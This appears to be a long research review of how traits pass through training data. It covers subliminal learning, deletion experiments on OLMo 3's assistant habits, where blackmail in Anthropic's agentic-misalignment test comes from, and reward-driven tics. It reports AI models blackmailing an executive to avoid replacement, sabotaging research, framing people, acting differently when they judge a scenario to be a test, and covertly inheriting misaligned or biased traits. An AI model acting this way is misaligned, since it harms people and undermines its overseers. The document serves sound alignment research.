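A teacher model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, so a filter that looks for the trait in the text won't catch it. Cloud and colleagues described this transfer in *Nature* in 2026 and call it subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers told GPT-4.1 to favor a particular animal or tree, had it produce data containing only numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student named the teacher's favorite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Numbers from a misaligned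 teacher also made a student produce harmful responses, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, and only some traits transfer. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the experiments as very fragile. For example, GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code.

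Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a frozen model. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 13% without them. Before training, the rate was 9%.

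*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* challenges the claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each setting and used up to a million examples instead of 10,000. The trait then transferred at every LoRA rank and also with full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning needed much more data. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

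This pattern fits one proposed mechanism. Teachers with different preferences would write the same next number in most places, but different numbers at a few "divergent tokens". Each of these tokens is a small clue to which teacher wrote the data. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues kept the student from learning to predict those tokens, and the trait no longer transferred. So a cause spread across many examples can still be concentrated in a small share of the tokens.

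Preference labels can carry a trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five number sequences for each prompt. They then told a copy of the model that it loved cats. The sequence this made most likely became the chosen response, and the one it made least likely became the rejected response. DPO on these pairs made the neutral model favor cats more than a control did, and swapping the labels made it favor them less. The effect was weaker for pandas. As with OLMo 3, whether the trait grew stronger or weaker depended on which response was labeled as chosen, even though neither response mentioned the trait.

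The sycophancy result differs from the original form of subliminal learning in several ways. The teachers were Qwen models and the student was OLMo 3, so the trait crossed between model families. Nobody had told a teacher to be sycophantic or filtered the responses to remove every trace of the trait. The responses were ordinary answers to ordinary requests, so they may contain a visible clue, such as a more accommodating tone. Much of the effect also came from the contrast between two teachers, whereas Cloud and colleagues' student imitated only one.

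Logit-linear selection is a closer parallel, since it selects ordinary preference pairs whose combined effect can transfer between models. According to lecture notes from MIT, this could happen because each example may be only weakly correlated with a behavior, but correlations in the same direction can add up to a visible change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) therefore looks for the hidden trait in the dataset as a whole. Its method recovered prompts describing the trait from pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, but not from randomly chosen pairs.

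For a trait like this, researchers would naturally remove a teacher instead of a set of pairs. They can keep the prompts, replace one teacher's responses with another's, and repeat the training, as Blank and colleagues did with OLMo 3 and others have done with Google's Gemini. This can show that a teacher is responsible for the trait even when no one can tell which of its responses passed it on.

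## Assistant habits in OLMo 3 that survived deletion

DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but other habits appear one stage earlier, during SFT. After SFT, for example, the model often tells upset users that their feelings are valid. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to trace seven such habits to particular SFT examples. Deletion clearly affected only one habit, refusal, although they had expected it to work.

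### Searching for the responsible examples

Repeating the full SFT stage for every deletion would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee used a smaller version of it. They trained a small LoRA adapter for the mid-trained 7B model on about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the SFT data for the version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering.

They chose habits that were more common after this training than before it:

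- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning toward the Chinese government's positions
- validating the user's feelings
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each habit, they wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

They scored every training example for its part in each habit in four ways. The first was EK-FAC, the influence-function method that Grosse and colleagues used. The second was a probe trained to tell responses with the habit from those without it, based on the model's internal activity. For the third, they measured how SFT had shifted the model's activity on questions that bring out the habit, then looked for training examples with a similar shift. For the fourth, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read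 each example and judged how much it might encourage the habit. They told it to ignore the topic and look for indirect influences such as tone and hedging.

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples from each ranking, retrained from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with a random deletion of the same size. At 10%, no method did better than random deletion for most habits. In a longer series of deletions, the both-sides habit declined at the same pace whether the examples were chosen by the judge or at random.

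Validating feelings is the most surprising case. Only 50 of the 25,000 examples (about 0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet the model validated feelings just as often after 10% of the examples, or 2,500, were deleted.

After the researchers removed the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks, the retrained model cited such frameworks much less, but probably only because the retraining had failed to produce a proper assistant. This model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit.

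With 100 questions per habit, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The low-compute model used in the experiment also gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model. The results apply only to post-training. When a reader objected that the study's title was misleading, one of the researchers agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data.

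### A control with a known cause

The searches might have failed because the scoring methods were bad, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on data where they knew the cause of the behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture produced emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behavior well beyond finance, while fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete, retrained the model without them, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers.

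| How the researchers chose the deleted examples | Share of the bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe worked well, so the failure on the assistant habits wasn't due to a broken procedure. EK-FAC was hardly better than random deletion. Without the random control, EK-FAC would have seemed to remove about a third of the misalignment, but most of that drop came from training on half as much data. EK-FAC deleted slightly more of the bad examples than activation differences did, but left twice as much misalignment. This may be because some bad examples matter more than others, or because the two training runs differed by chance.

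This control was much easier than the real task because bad advice made up half of the data, a reader could recognize it, and the deletion was large enough to remove all of it. The result does not show that the same methods could find 50 influential examples among 25,000. A closer test would be to plant a new habit in 1% of the SFT data and check whether the methods could find and remove it.

### Habits that appear after training on code

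Rosser and Lee also trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every habit except refusal became more common, although bold type and validating feelings increased less than they did with the full mixture. After training on only coding problems, the model began to present both sides of questions and lean liberal.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) had already found that fine-tuning a base model on a single narrow task, such as writing poems or solving math problems, can make it follow instructions in general. The paper calls this implicit instruction tuning, because training a model on poems isn't meant to teach it to answer other questions.

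The coding result helps explain why deletion failed. If coding examples are enough to produce the both-sides habit, deleting the examples that discuss controversial questions leaves plenty of data that will still produce it, since code makes up about 30% of the full SFT dataset. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also gives this kind of redundancy as a reason deletion can fail.

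Bold type allowed a more direct test, because its marks are easy to find. Rosser and Lee report that they stripped the marks from the training data and retrained the model, but it used bold in just as many answers. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude reported that removing the marks did reduce bold, if they were removed from the right data and not just from the coding examples.

In the original study, the share of answers with bold rose from 29% before SFT to 96% after it. The reader's replication also found a higher starting share, 69% when using a chat format, possibly because the questions were different. If that figure is right, the model already had much of the habit before SFT. But if removing the marks from the SFT data does reduce bold type, the formatting of that data still matters. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and asked for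 the original code, so the result remains unsettled.

### Why refusal was different

Deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse less, and training on code alone did not make it refuse more. Rosser and Lee then added the top 25% of examples from these rankings to the coding data. The resulting model refused again, and more often than the model trained without the top 10%. So the selected examples were needed for much of the habit and could restore it. But a quarter of the dataset contains much more than refusals, so adding a random quarter would have been a useful comparison.

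The makeup of the SFT data may explain why refusal was easier to delete. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4%, came from three safety datasets. A sample of 25,000 with the same proportions would contain about 1,000 of them, so even the 10% deletion could have removed them all. Refusals are also easy to recognize, and solutions to programming problems rarely contain any. Like the harmful compliance in OLMo 2, refusal came from a fairly small set of examples.

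### Were the habits already there?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the other habits. SFT may teach them, with the cause spread throughout the data. Or the mid-trained model may already have them as part of an assistant character, which SFT on almost any assistant data would bring out.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces the idea of elicitation to a 2023 proposal by Zhou and colleagues that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style to use with users. The paper also notes critics' objection that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a lot of fine-tuning. The proposal is about capabilities, but the same question arises for habits.

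OLMo 3 was trained on assistant-like text before SFT. About 6% of its mid-training data was instruction examples and another 8% was reasoning traces, some of them from QwQ-32B, which also generated many of the SFT responses. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, made a similar point in a comment on the study. He added that a former head of OLMo's post-training had told him the distinction between mid-training and SFT was becoming less clear.

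Only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable, so Rosser and Lee had to get it to act as an assistant before they could see whether it already had the habits. They tried starting its reasoning with "Okay," and separately tried counting only the usable answers. Both changes brought its scores closer to those of the fine-tuned model. The difference disappeared for some habits but remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the three habits that coding data had brought out least.

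In another test, the researchers cut off the released model's responses just before a habit appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The continuations showed most of the habits, but not refusal or validating feelings, so the researchers concluded that SFT had taught those two.

These checks support elicitation, but each has a weakness. Only 4 to 30 of the mid-trained model's answers (4% to 30%) were usable, depending on the habit. In the cut-off test, a model that already had the habit wrote the opening, which may have led the other model toward the habit.

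The low-compute training setup may also favor elicitation. Training a small addition on 1% of the data might be enough to bring out an existing character but not to teach much that is new. The full SFT stage could teach more, so deletion might have a larger effect there.

### Starting before mid-training

To test whether the habits come from mid-training, Rosser and Lee repeated the SFT on the model from before mid-training, which amounts to deleting all the mid-training data. This model almost never gave a usable answer at first, and it needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. It then showed mostly the same habits, so they don't depend on mid-training.

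Mid-training seemed to make the habits easier to bring out. When the researchers started from the model from before mid-training, coding data alone fell further short of the full SFT mixture in producing the habits. Deletion also worked somewhat better, especially the 10% deletion for validating feelings. Some of that improvement may not be real, though, because models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants in general.

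The assistant character could come from pretraining instead. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from the internal activity of early OLMo 3 checkpoints. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and steering with them still worked on the fully trained assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction for the assistant character from finished models and used it to steer their base models. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people, which the paper takes as a sign that the assistant character mainly builds on human characters learned in pretraining.

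Both results show that the ingredients exist early in training. But steering pushes a model toward a trait, so it does not show how strongly the model would express the trait on its own, or which later data would bring it out.

Sycophancy has been measured more directly. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models a moral scenario with an answer already filled in, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often models abandoned the answer after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix.

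However, the scenarios in which the finished model was most likely to give in depended mainly on post-training. Checkpoints from before post-training explained at most 15% of this pattern beyond what the models' answers without pressure predicted. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, the SFT checkpoint explained 89%. A model can therefore enter SFT with a general tendency and learn during SFT when to act on it. Rosser and Lee's average scores would not show the effect of a deletion that changed where a habit appeared but not how often.

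### A signal in every example

Elicitation does not explain the habit of validating feelings very well. According to the researchers' tests, SFT taught this habit, but deleting examples from the SFT data did not remove it from the mid-trained model. A cause spread across the data would fit better.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* that a signal spread across the data can survive thorough filtering. They told a teacher model to love the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then removed every response in which a word filter or a language model found a trace of this preference. Other models trained on the remaining responses still came to favor the United Kingdom, even when a different model had first paraphrased every response.

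The effect's strength depended on the share of examples that came from the biased teacher, not on their number. With Catholicism as the target, 2,000 such examples out of 5,000 had as strong an effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. If every example carries a little of the signal, deleting 10% of them leaves the share of examples that carry it at 100%.

One of the researchers behind this attack suggested in a comment that both explanations may be partly right. Small clues throughout the data could strengthen a character that the model already has, and that character's other habits would then appear too. In reply, one of the OLMo researchers favored a simpler account of the attack, in which each response leans slightly toward the target in a way that an expert on Catholicism might notice.

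Training on code alone can't show where these habits come from, because the coding solutions came from teacher models that may have the same habits. A better test would swap teachers, as Blank and colleagues did, and use one that lacks a given habit. If the student still acquires the habit, the solutions are probably eliciting something it learned earlier. If it doesn't, the original teacher was passing the habit on through its code.

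## Where blackmail in test scenarios came from

Rosser and Lee studied mostly harmless habits. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tried to find the source of a harmful one, their models' use of blackmail in a well-known test. Anthropic added new training data and inferred where the blackmail came from by seeing which data reduced it. Google DeepMind kept the prompts in a training set but changed which model wrote the responses.

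### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* introduced the test in 2025. A model plays Alex, an AI that reads and sends email at a fictional company. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe Alex that afternoon and install a system with a more global outlook. They also show that he is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to blackmail him, but it can send emails without approval.

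The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail would look like the only option. Employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. The results therefore show what models do under extreme pressure, not how often they blackmail people in ordinary use, where Anthropic knew of no cases.

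They ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, so the only motive left was the threat of replacement. The table shows how often some of the models attempted blackmail.

| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
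| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model attempted blackmail. A smaller change, adding an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage and two similar rules, lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

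In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice, so this does not prove that the conclusion caused the difference.

### Anthropic's three hypotheses

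Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the behavior of the Claude 4 models:

- The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
- Claude had generalized badly from some other part of its training, such as the data meant to improve its capabilities.
- The safety training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave. The researchers call these expectations the pretraining prior.

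They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools such as email. According to this explanation, Claude treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

A related test gives the model an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so stepping out of character can't be the whole explanation.

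The researchers also looked at whether post-training made the problem worse. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, describes a scaled-down run of the company's post-training on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off early. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, even the baseline model became better behaved during training. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against the first two hypotheses.

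It is decent evidence against the first but much weaker evidence about the second, because the reinforcement learning used only tasks that targeted harmlessness. If Claude 4 had learned ruthlessness from tasks that rewarded it for reaching a goal, a run without those tasks would not have shown it. The direct test would be to repeat Claude 4's post-training with and without the suspected tasks. Kutasov and colleagues mention such comparisons as part of Anthropic's usual process but don't report one for blackmail.

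### What Anthropic's remedies did

If the pretraining prior was responsible, changing it should reduce blackmail. To test this, the researchers generated 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. They trained a base model on these stories and then on a general set of chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar situations. With a much larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

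The researchers also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of chats. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training added | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI turns down similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its values | about 30 million | 3% |
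| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked best for its size, even though it looked least like the tests. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the constitution more closely, and this rewriting was crucial. When the researchers skipped it, the model's rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

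Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This is weaker evidence of good behavior for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the scenarios resembling the test.

### Evidence from additions and the press reports

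Kutasov and colleagues' remedies all added something rather than deleting pretraining data, and an addition can stop a behavior regardless of its origin. Stories about principled AIs might reduce blackmail whether Claude learned it from science fiction, from novels about desperate people, or from a flaw in post-training. The researchers are unsure why the stories helped. They wrote many of the stories to portray good psychological health, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

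When Tice and colleagues retrained a model without text about AI, it made fewer misaligned choices, which gives Anthropic's explanation some support. However, OpenAI points out that the experiment did not cover frontier models, the post-training that teaches such models to reason, or realistic tasks in which a model acts on its own.

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic was more definite elsewhere, stating that the cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes this statement and presents it as the company's view.

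Other reports went further. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) said that Anthropic had "traced" the behavior to science fiction, although it later calls the explanation plausible and says it is hard to know whether it is complete. The headlines of Leistner's *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (2026) and Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer* also made the question sound settled. No experiment had shown that Claude would stop blackmailing people if Anthropic removed those stories from its pretraining data.

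### Which training stage mattered for Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team first tried to identify which training stage was responsible. It took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them Gemini's usual SFT, and compared them with the production models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports very similar results on safety tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task, and responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The later stages, including reinforcement learning, had apparently changed little.

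The blackmail test was not on that list, and the researchers warn against applying the finding to other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case the result reflects a weakness in Gemini's training rather than the importance of SFT in general. Another asked how much of the behavior came from SFT and how much from pretraining. The comparison can't separate the two, because every model in it had been through both.

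### The same prompts with different teachers

To separate the two stages, Google DeepMind took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to them. One set was the original OLMo data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three. The researchers then tested three traits that Gemini has after its usual SFT:

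- **Blackmail:** how often the model attempts it in a modified version of Anthropic's test.
- **Date confusion:** how often the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarize documents with that date.
- **Negative emotion:** how much distress the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

Blackmail and date confusion depended on where the student's training answers came from. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and largely disappeared with the original OLMo answers. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the answers.

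The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so they were not simply copying their teachers' scores. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the answers in the OLMo data and had attempted blackmail in 79% of runs in Anthropic's original test, yet Gemini rarely attempted it after training on those answers. QwQ-32B's share of the answers may have diluted the effect, or the difference between the two versions of the test may explain the low rate. In any case, a teacher's own blackmail rate does not reliably predict how often a student trained on its answers will attempt blackmail.

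Training on the OLMo answers made Gemini less willing to blackmail Kyle, not just less capable of noticing the chance. Gemini noticed it only slightly less often than it did with other teachers, and in the runs where it did notice, its rate of blackmail was the lowest. OLMo 3 itself probably doesn't attempt blackmail because it fails to notice the opportunity, which its reasoning almost never mentions.

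By contrast, negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with OLMo's, and which model answered the prompts made little difference. Pretraining also seemed to matter, because OLMo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on the same OLMo data.

### Swapping answers instead of deleting them

The researchers next looked for the specific answers that made the difference. They picked out 540 prompts on which either Gemini or OLMo's teachers had answered by playing a role, and 734 on which either answer mentioned a date. For each group, they replaced only that group's Gemini answers with those from OLMo's teachers. Swapping the role-play answers removed blackmail, and swapping the answers with dates removed date confusion. But when they dropped the same prompts from the training data instead, both traits remained almost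 unchanged.

An example with invented numbers shows how replacing 5% of the answers can remove a trait when deleting them does not. Suppose the model's behavior in the blackmail test is a weighted average over its training answers. Each of the 540 role-play answers has a weight of 10, because role-play resembles the test, and each of the other 9,460 has a weight of 0.1. Every Gemini answer points toward blackmail, and every OLMo answer points away from it.

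| Role-play prompts | Other prompts | Blackmail in the example | Blackmail in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | 100% | Present |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | 15% | Removed |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | 100% | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | 85% | Present |

Dropping the role-play prompts removes their weight along with their answers, so the remaining Gemini answers determine the outcome, even if each one is weak. Swapping the answers keeps that weight and uses it to train against the trait. Google DeepMind says that when researchers remove examples of a behavior, related behavior "leaks in" to fill the gap.

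The same Google DeepMind team reports another result consistent with this in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. Many answers in a set of artificial chats opened by validating the user's emotions, so the team deleted every chat with such an opening and retrained Gemini 3 Flash. The share of the model's answers that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%.

Google DeepMind compares swapping training answers to activation patching, a technique from mechanistic interpretability. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copy a component's activity from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the component carries information about the country. Researchers could instead set the activity to zero, but the component may never normally have that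 value, and the resulting damage can be hard to interpret. Swapping training answers also replaces one normal value with another, but researchers then measure the trained model's behavior instead of its next word.

Deleting a few training examples barely changes a behavior whose cause is spread across many of them, and if researchers delete most of them, the model might overfit the rest. Researchers can instead replace any share of the answers, even all of them, while keeping the prompts and the amount of data the same.

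However, a swap also changes what the result means, because the OLMo answers replaced one lesson in role-play with another. Swapping the labels on OLMo 2's preference pairs had a similar effect, teaching the model to refuse. The role-play answers were not necessary for blackmail in the sense that applies to deletion experiments, since the trait survived without them, although Google DeepMind calls them necessary. The last row of the table is better evidence that they can cause blackmail, because Gemini's answers to 540 prompts were enough to produce it in a model that otherwise learned from OLMo's answers.

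### How specific the causes were

The researchers also swapped answers at random, and date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, roughly in line with a weighted average. Replacing 7% of the answers at random would therefore have had only a small effect, whereas replacing the 734 that involved dates removed the trait. None of the other groups of answers they tried affected date confusion more than expected, so the effect seems specific to answers involving dates.

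The link between blackmail and role-play is less specific, and role-play may be one of several causes. A fairly small random share of Gemini answers was enough to produce blackmail, and the results were noisier. Almost every group of answers that the researchers swapped had some effect. One group consisted of answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset that Gemini or OLMo's teachers had refused. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts, less than 1% of the data, made an otherwise OLMo-trained model attempt blackmail more often.

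Google DeepMind nevertheless thinks that Gemini attempts blackmail because it tends to role-play, and Gemini's written reasoning offers some support for this. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a Google DeepMind paper, examines cases in which Gemini recognized that a scenario was artificial. Gemini behaved better than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, but worse when it took it for a puzzle or fiction. In one run of the blackmail test, it wrote that the "solution" was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle". The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and that they have no direct evidence that seeing the test as a game caused the blackmail.

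### Which explanations the results weaken

Google DeepMind started with seven explanations for why filtering SFT data often fails. The table combines the two that concern prompts and gives the evidence for blackmail and date confusion.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Against: OLMo's answers largely removed it |
| The SFT prompts encourage the trait or leave the right behavior unclear | Against: with the same prompts, the result depended on the teacher |
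| Subliminal learning between models with the same initial parameters | Against: Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different ones |
| SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, so it adopts everything it read about Gemini in pretraining | Against a simple version: the three traits responded differently |
| The SFT answers suggest an assistant character that would also have the trait | Still possible |
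| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalizes from them | Still possible |

The last two explanations are hard to tell apart. If Gemini's answers to cooking questions suggest a playful character, a model might generalize from that character and play along with a blackmail plot too. Alternatively, the answers might contain traces of role-play too faint for any filter to flag. The researchers think the steady effect of random swaps slightly favors the first of these, but they consider the question open. Either explanation would also fit the OLMo 3 habits that survived deletion.

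These results come from an informal research update on one pretrained model. Date confusion may not be specific to Google's models. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and Alibaba's Qwen, and found nearly as much date confusion in Qwen as in Gemma.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

Anthropic attributes the blackmail to pretraining and Google DeepMind attributes it to SFT, but their explanations are about different models. Claude 4 could have fallen back on its pretraining because its safety training never covered tool use, while Gemini 3 Flash learned blackmail from another Gemini model's answers.

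The two accounts also trace the behavior back to different points. Google DeepMind traced it to the teacher's answers but did not ask where the teacher had acquired it. An earlier Gemini model might have learned from fiction how a cornered AI behaves and passed the behavior to its successors through SFT. Both accounts describe the model as playing a part in a drama. But Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail mostly when it said the situation was real, whereas Gemini was more likely to misbehave when it interpreted the scenario as a game.

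Anthropic's explanation would be hard to defend if it were meant to apply to every model. Gemini 3 Flash's pretraining data presumably included plenty of stories about dangerous AI, yet 10,000 general-purpose answers were enough to make blackmail rare, though nobody had selected them to teach good conduct with email. This suggests that a model with a gap in its safety training does not always revert to blackmail.

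The success of Anthropic's remedies is also only weak evidence that Claude's blackmail came from pretraining, because similar remedies helped Gemini 3 Flash, whose blackmail came largely from its SFT answers. When Google DeepMind tried them, chats in which the model gave thoughtful advice improved its results on all four alignment tests, including the one based on Anthropic's scenarios. Documents describing good behavior improved its results on most of the tests.

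Google DeepMind's method could test this more directly. Anthropic could train copies of Claude Sonnet 4's base model on the same prompts, each with answers from a different teacher model. If the blackmail rate stayed high with every teacher, pretraining would be the more likely source. If the rate varied with the teacher, the stories about evil AI would matter much less than the headlines suggested.

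## Behaviors taught by reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind was able to swap Gemini's SFT answers because they existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its training responses, called rollouts, during training, so deleting an early one also changes the later ones. The behavior may also come from the grader's scores, in which case no particular set of texts causes it.

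### What a deletion should leave unchanged

In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm converts their scores into advantages:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Each response's score also helps set the advantages of the others in its group, so anyone who deletes a response has to decide whether to recompute the advantages of the rest.

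Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the larger problem by analyzing one round of training at a time. They treat the latest batch of data as fixed and estimate how each item changed the model during that round. This approach is practical but can't trace a behavior to something the model wrote many rounds earlier.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define deletion over the whole run. In the form used for other deletions, their definition is:

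effect of a response = B(original run) − B(run without it, with later responses generated anew)

Deleting training data affects the final model in two ways. First, it changes the parameters, and that change carries through later training steps even if the later responses stay the same. Second, the changed model writes different responses, and training on them changes it further. An effect can also reverse over time. In a simulated spacecraft landing, training on some actions that steadied the craft looked harmful at first but improved the final model.

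Liu and colleagues tested their estimates by retraining two simulated robots. Leaving out the effect of new responses barely changed the linear datamodeling scores, which were 0.191 instead of 0.192 for one robot and 0.218 in both cases for the other. But these scores are low, and the test covered only two rounds of training, so differences in the responses had little time to build up. The researchers say the effect of new responses could be larger elsewhere.

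Deleting responses may be the wrong experiment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reward slightly favors responses that mention goblins, so each round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.1. A model that starts at 1% reaches 54% after 50 rounds. If researchers delete the goblin responses from the first ten rounds, and the odds do not change during those rounds, the model reaches 31% by round 50 and 54% by round 60. The deletion only delays the behavior, because the model keeps writing new goblin responses and the reward keeps favoring them. Removing the preference from the reward would leave the rate at 1%.

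### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

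The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

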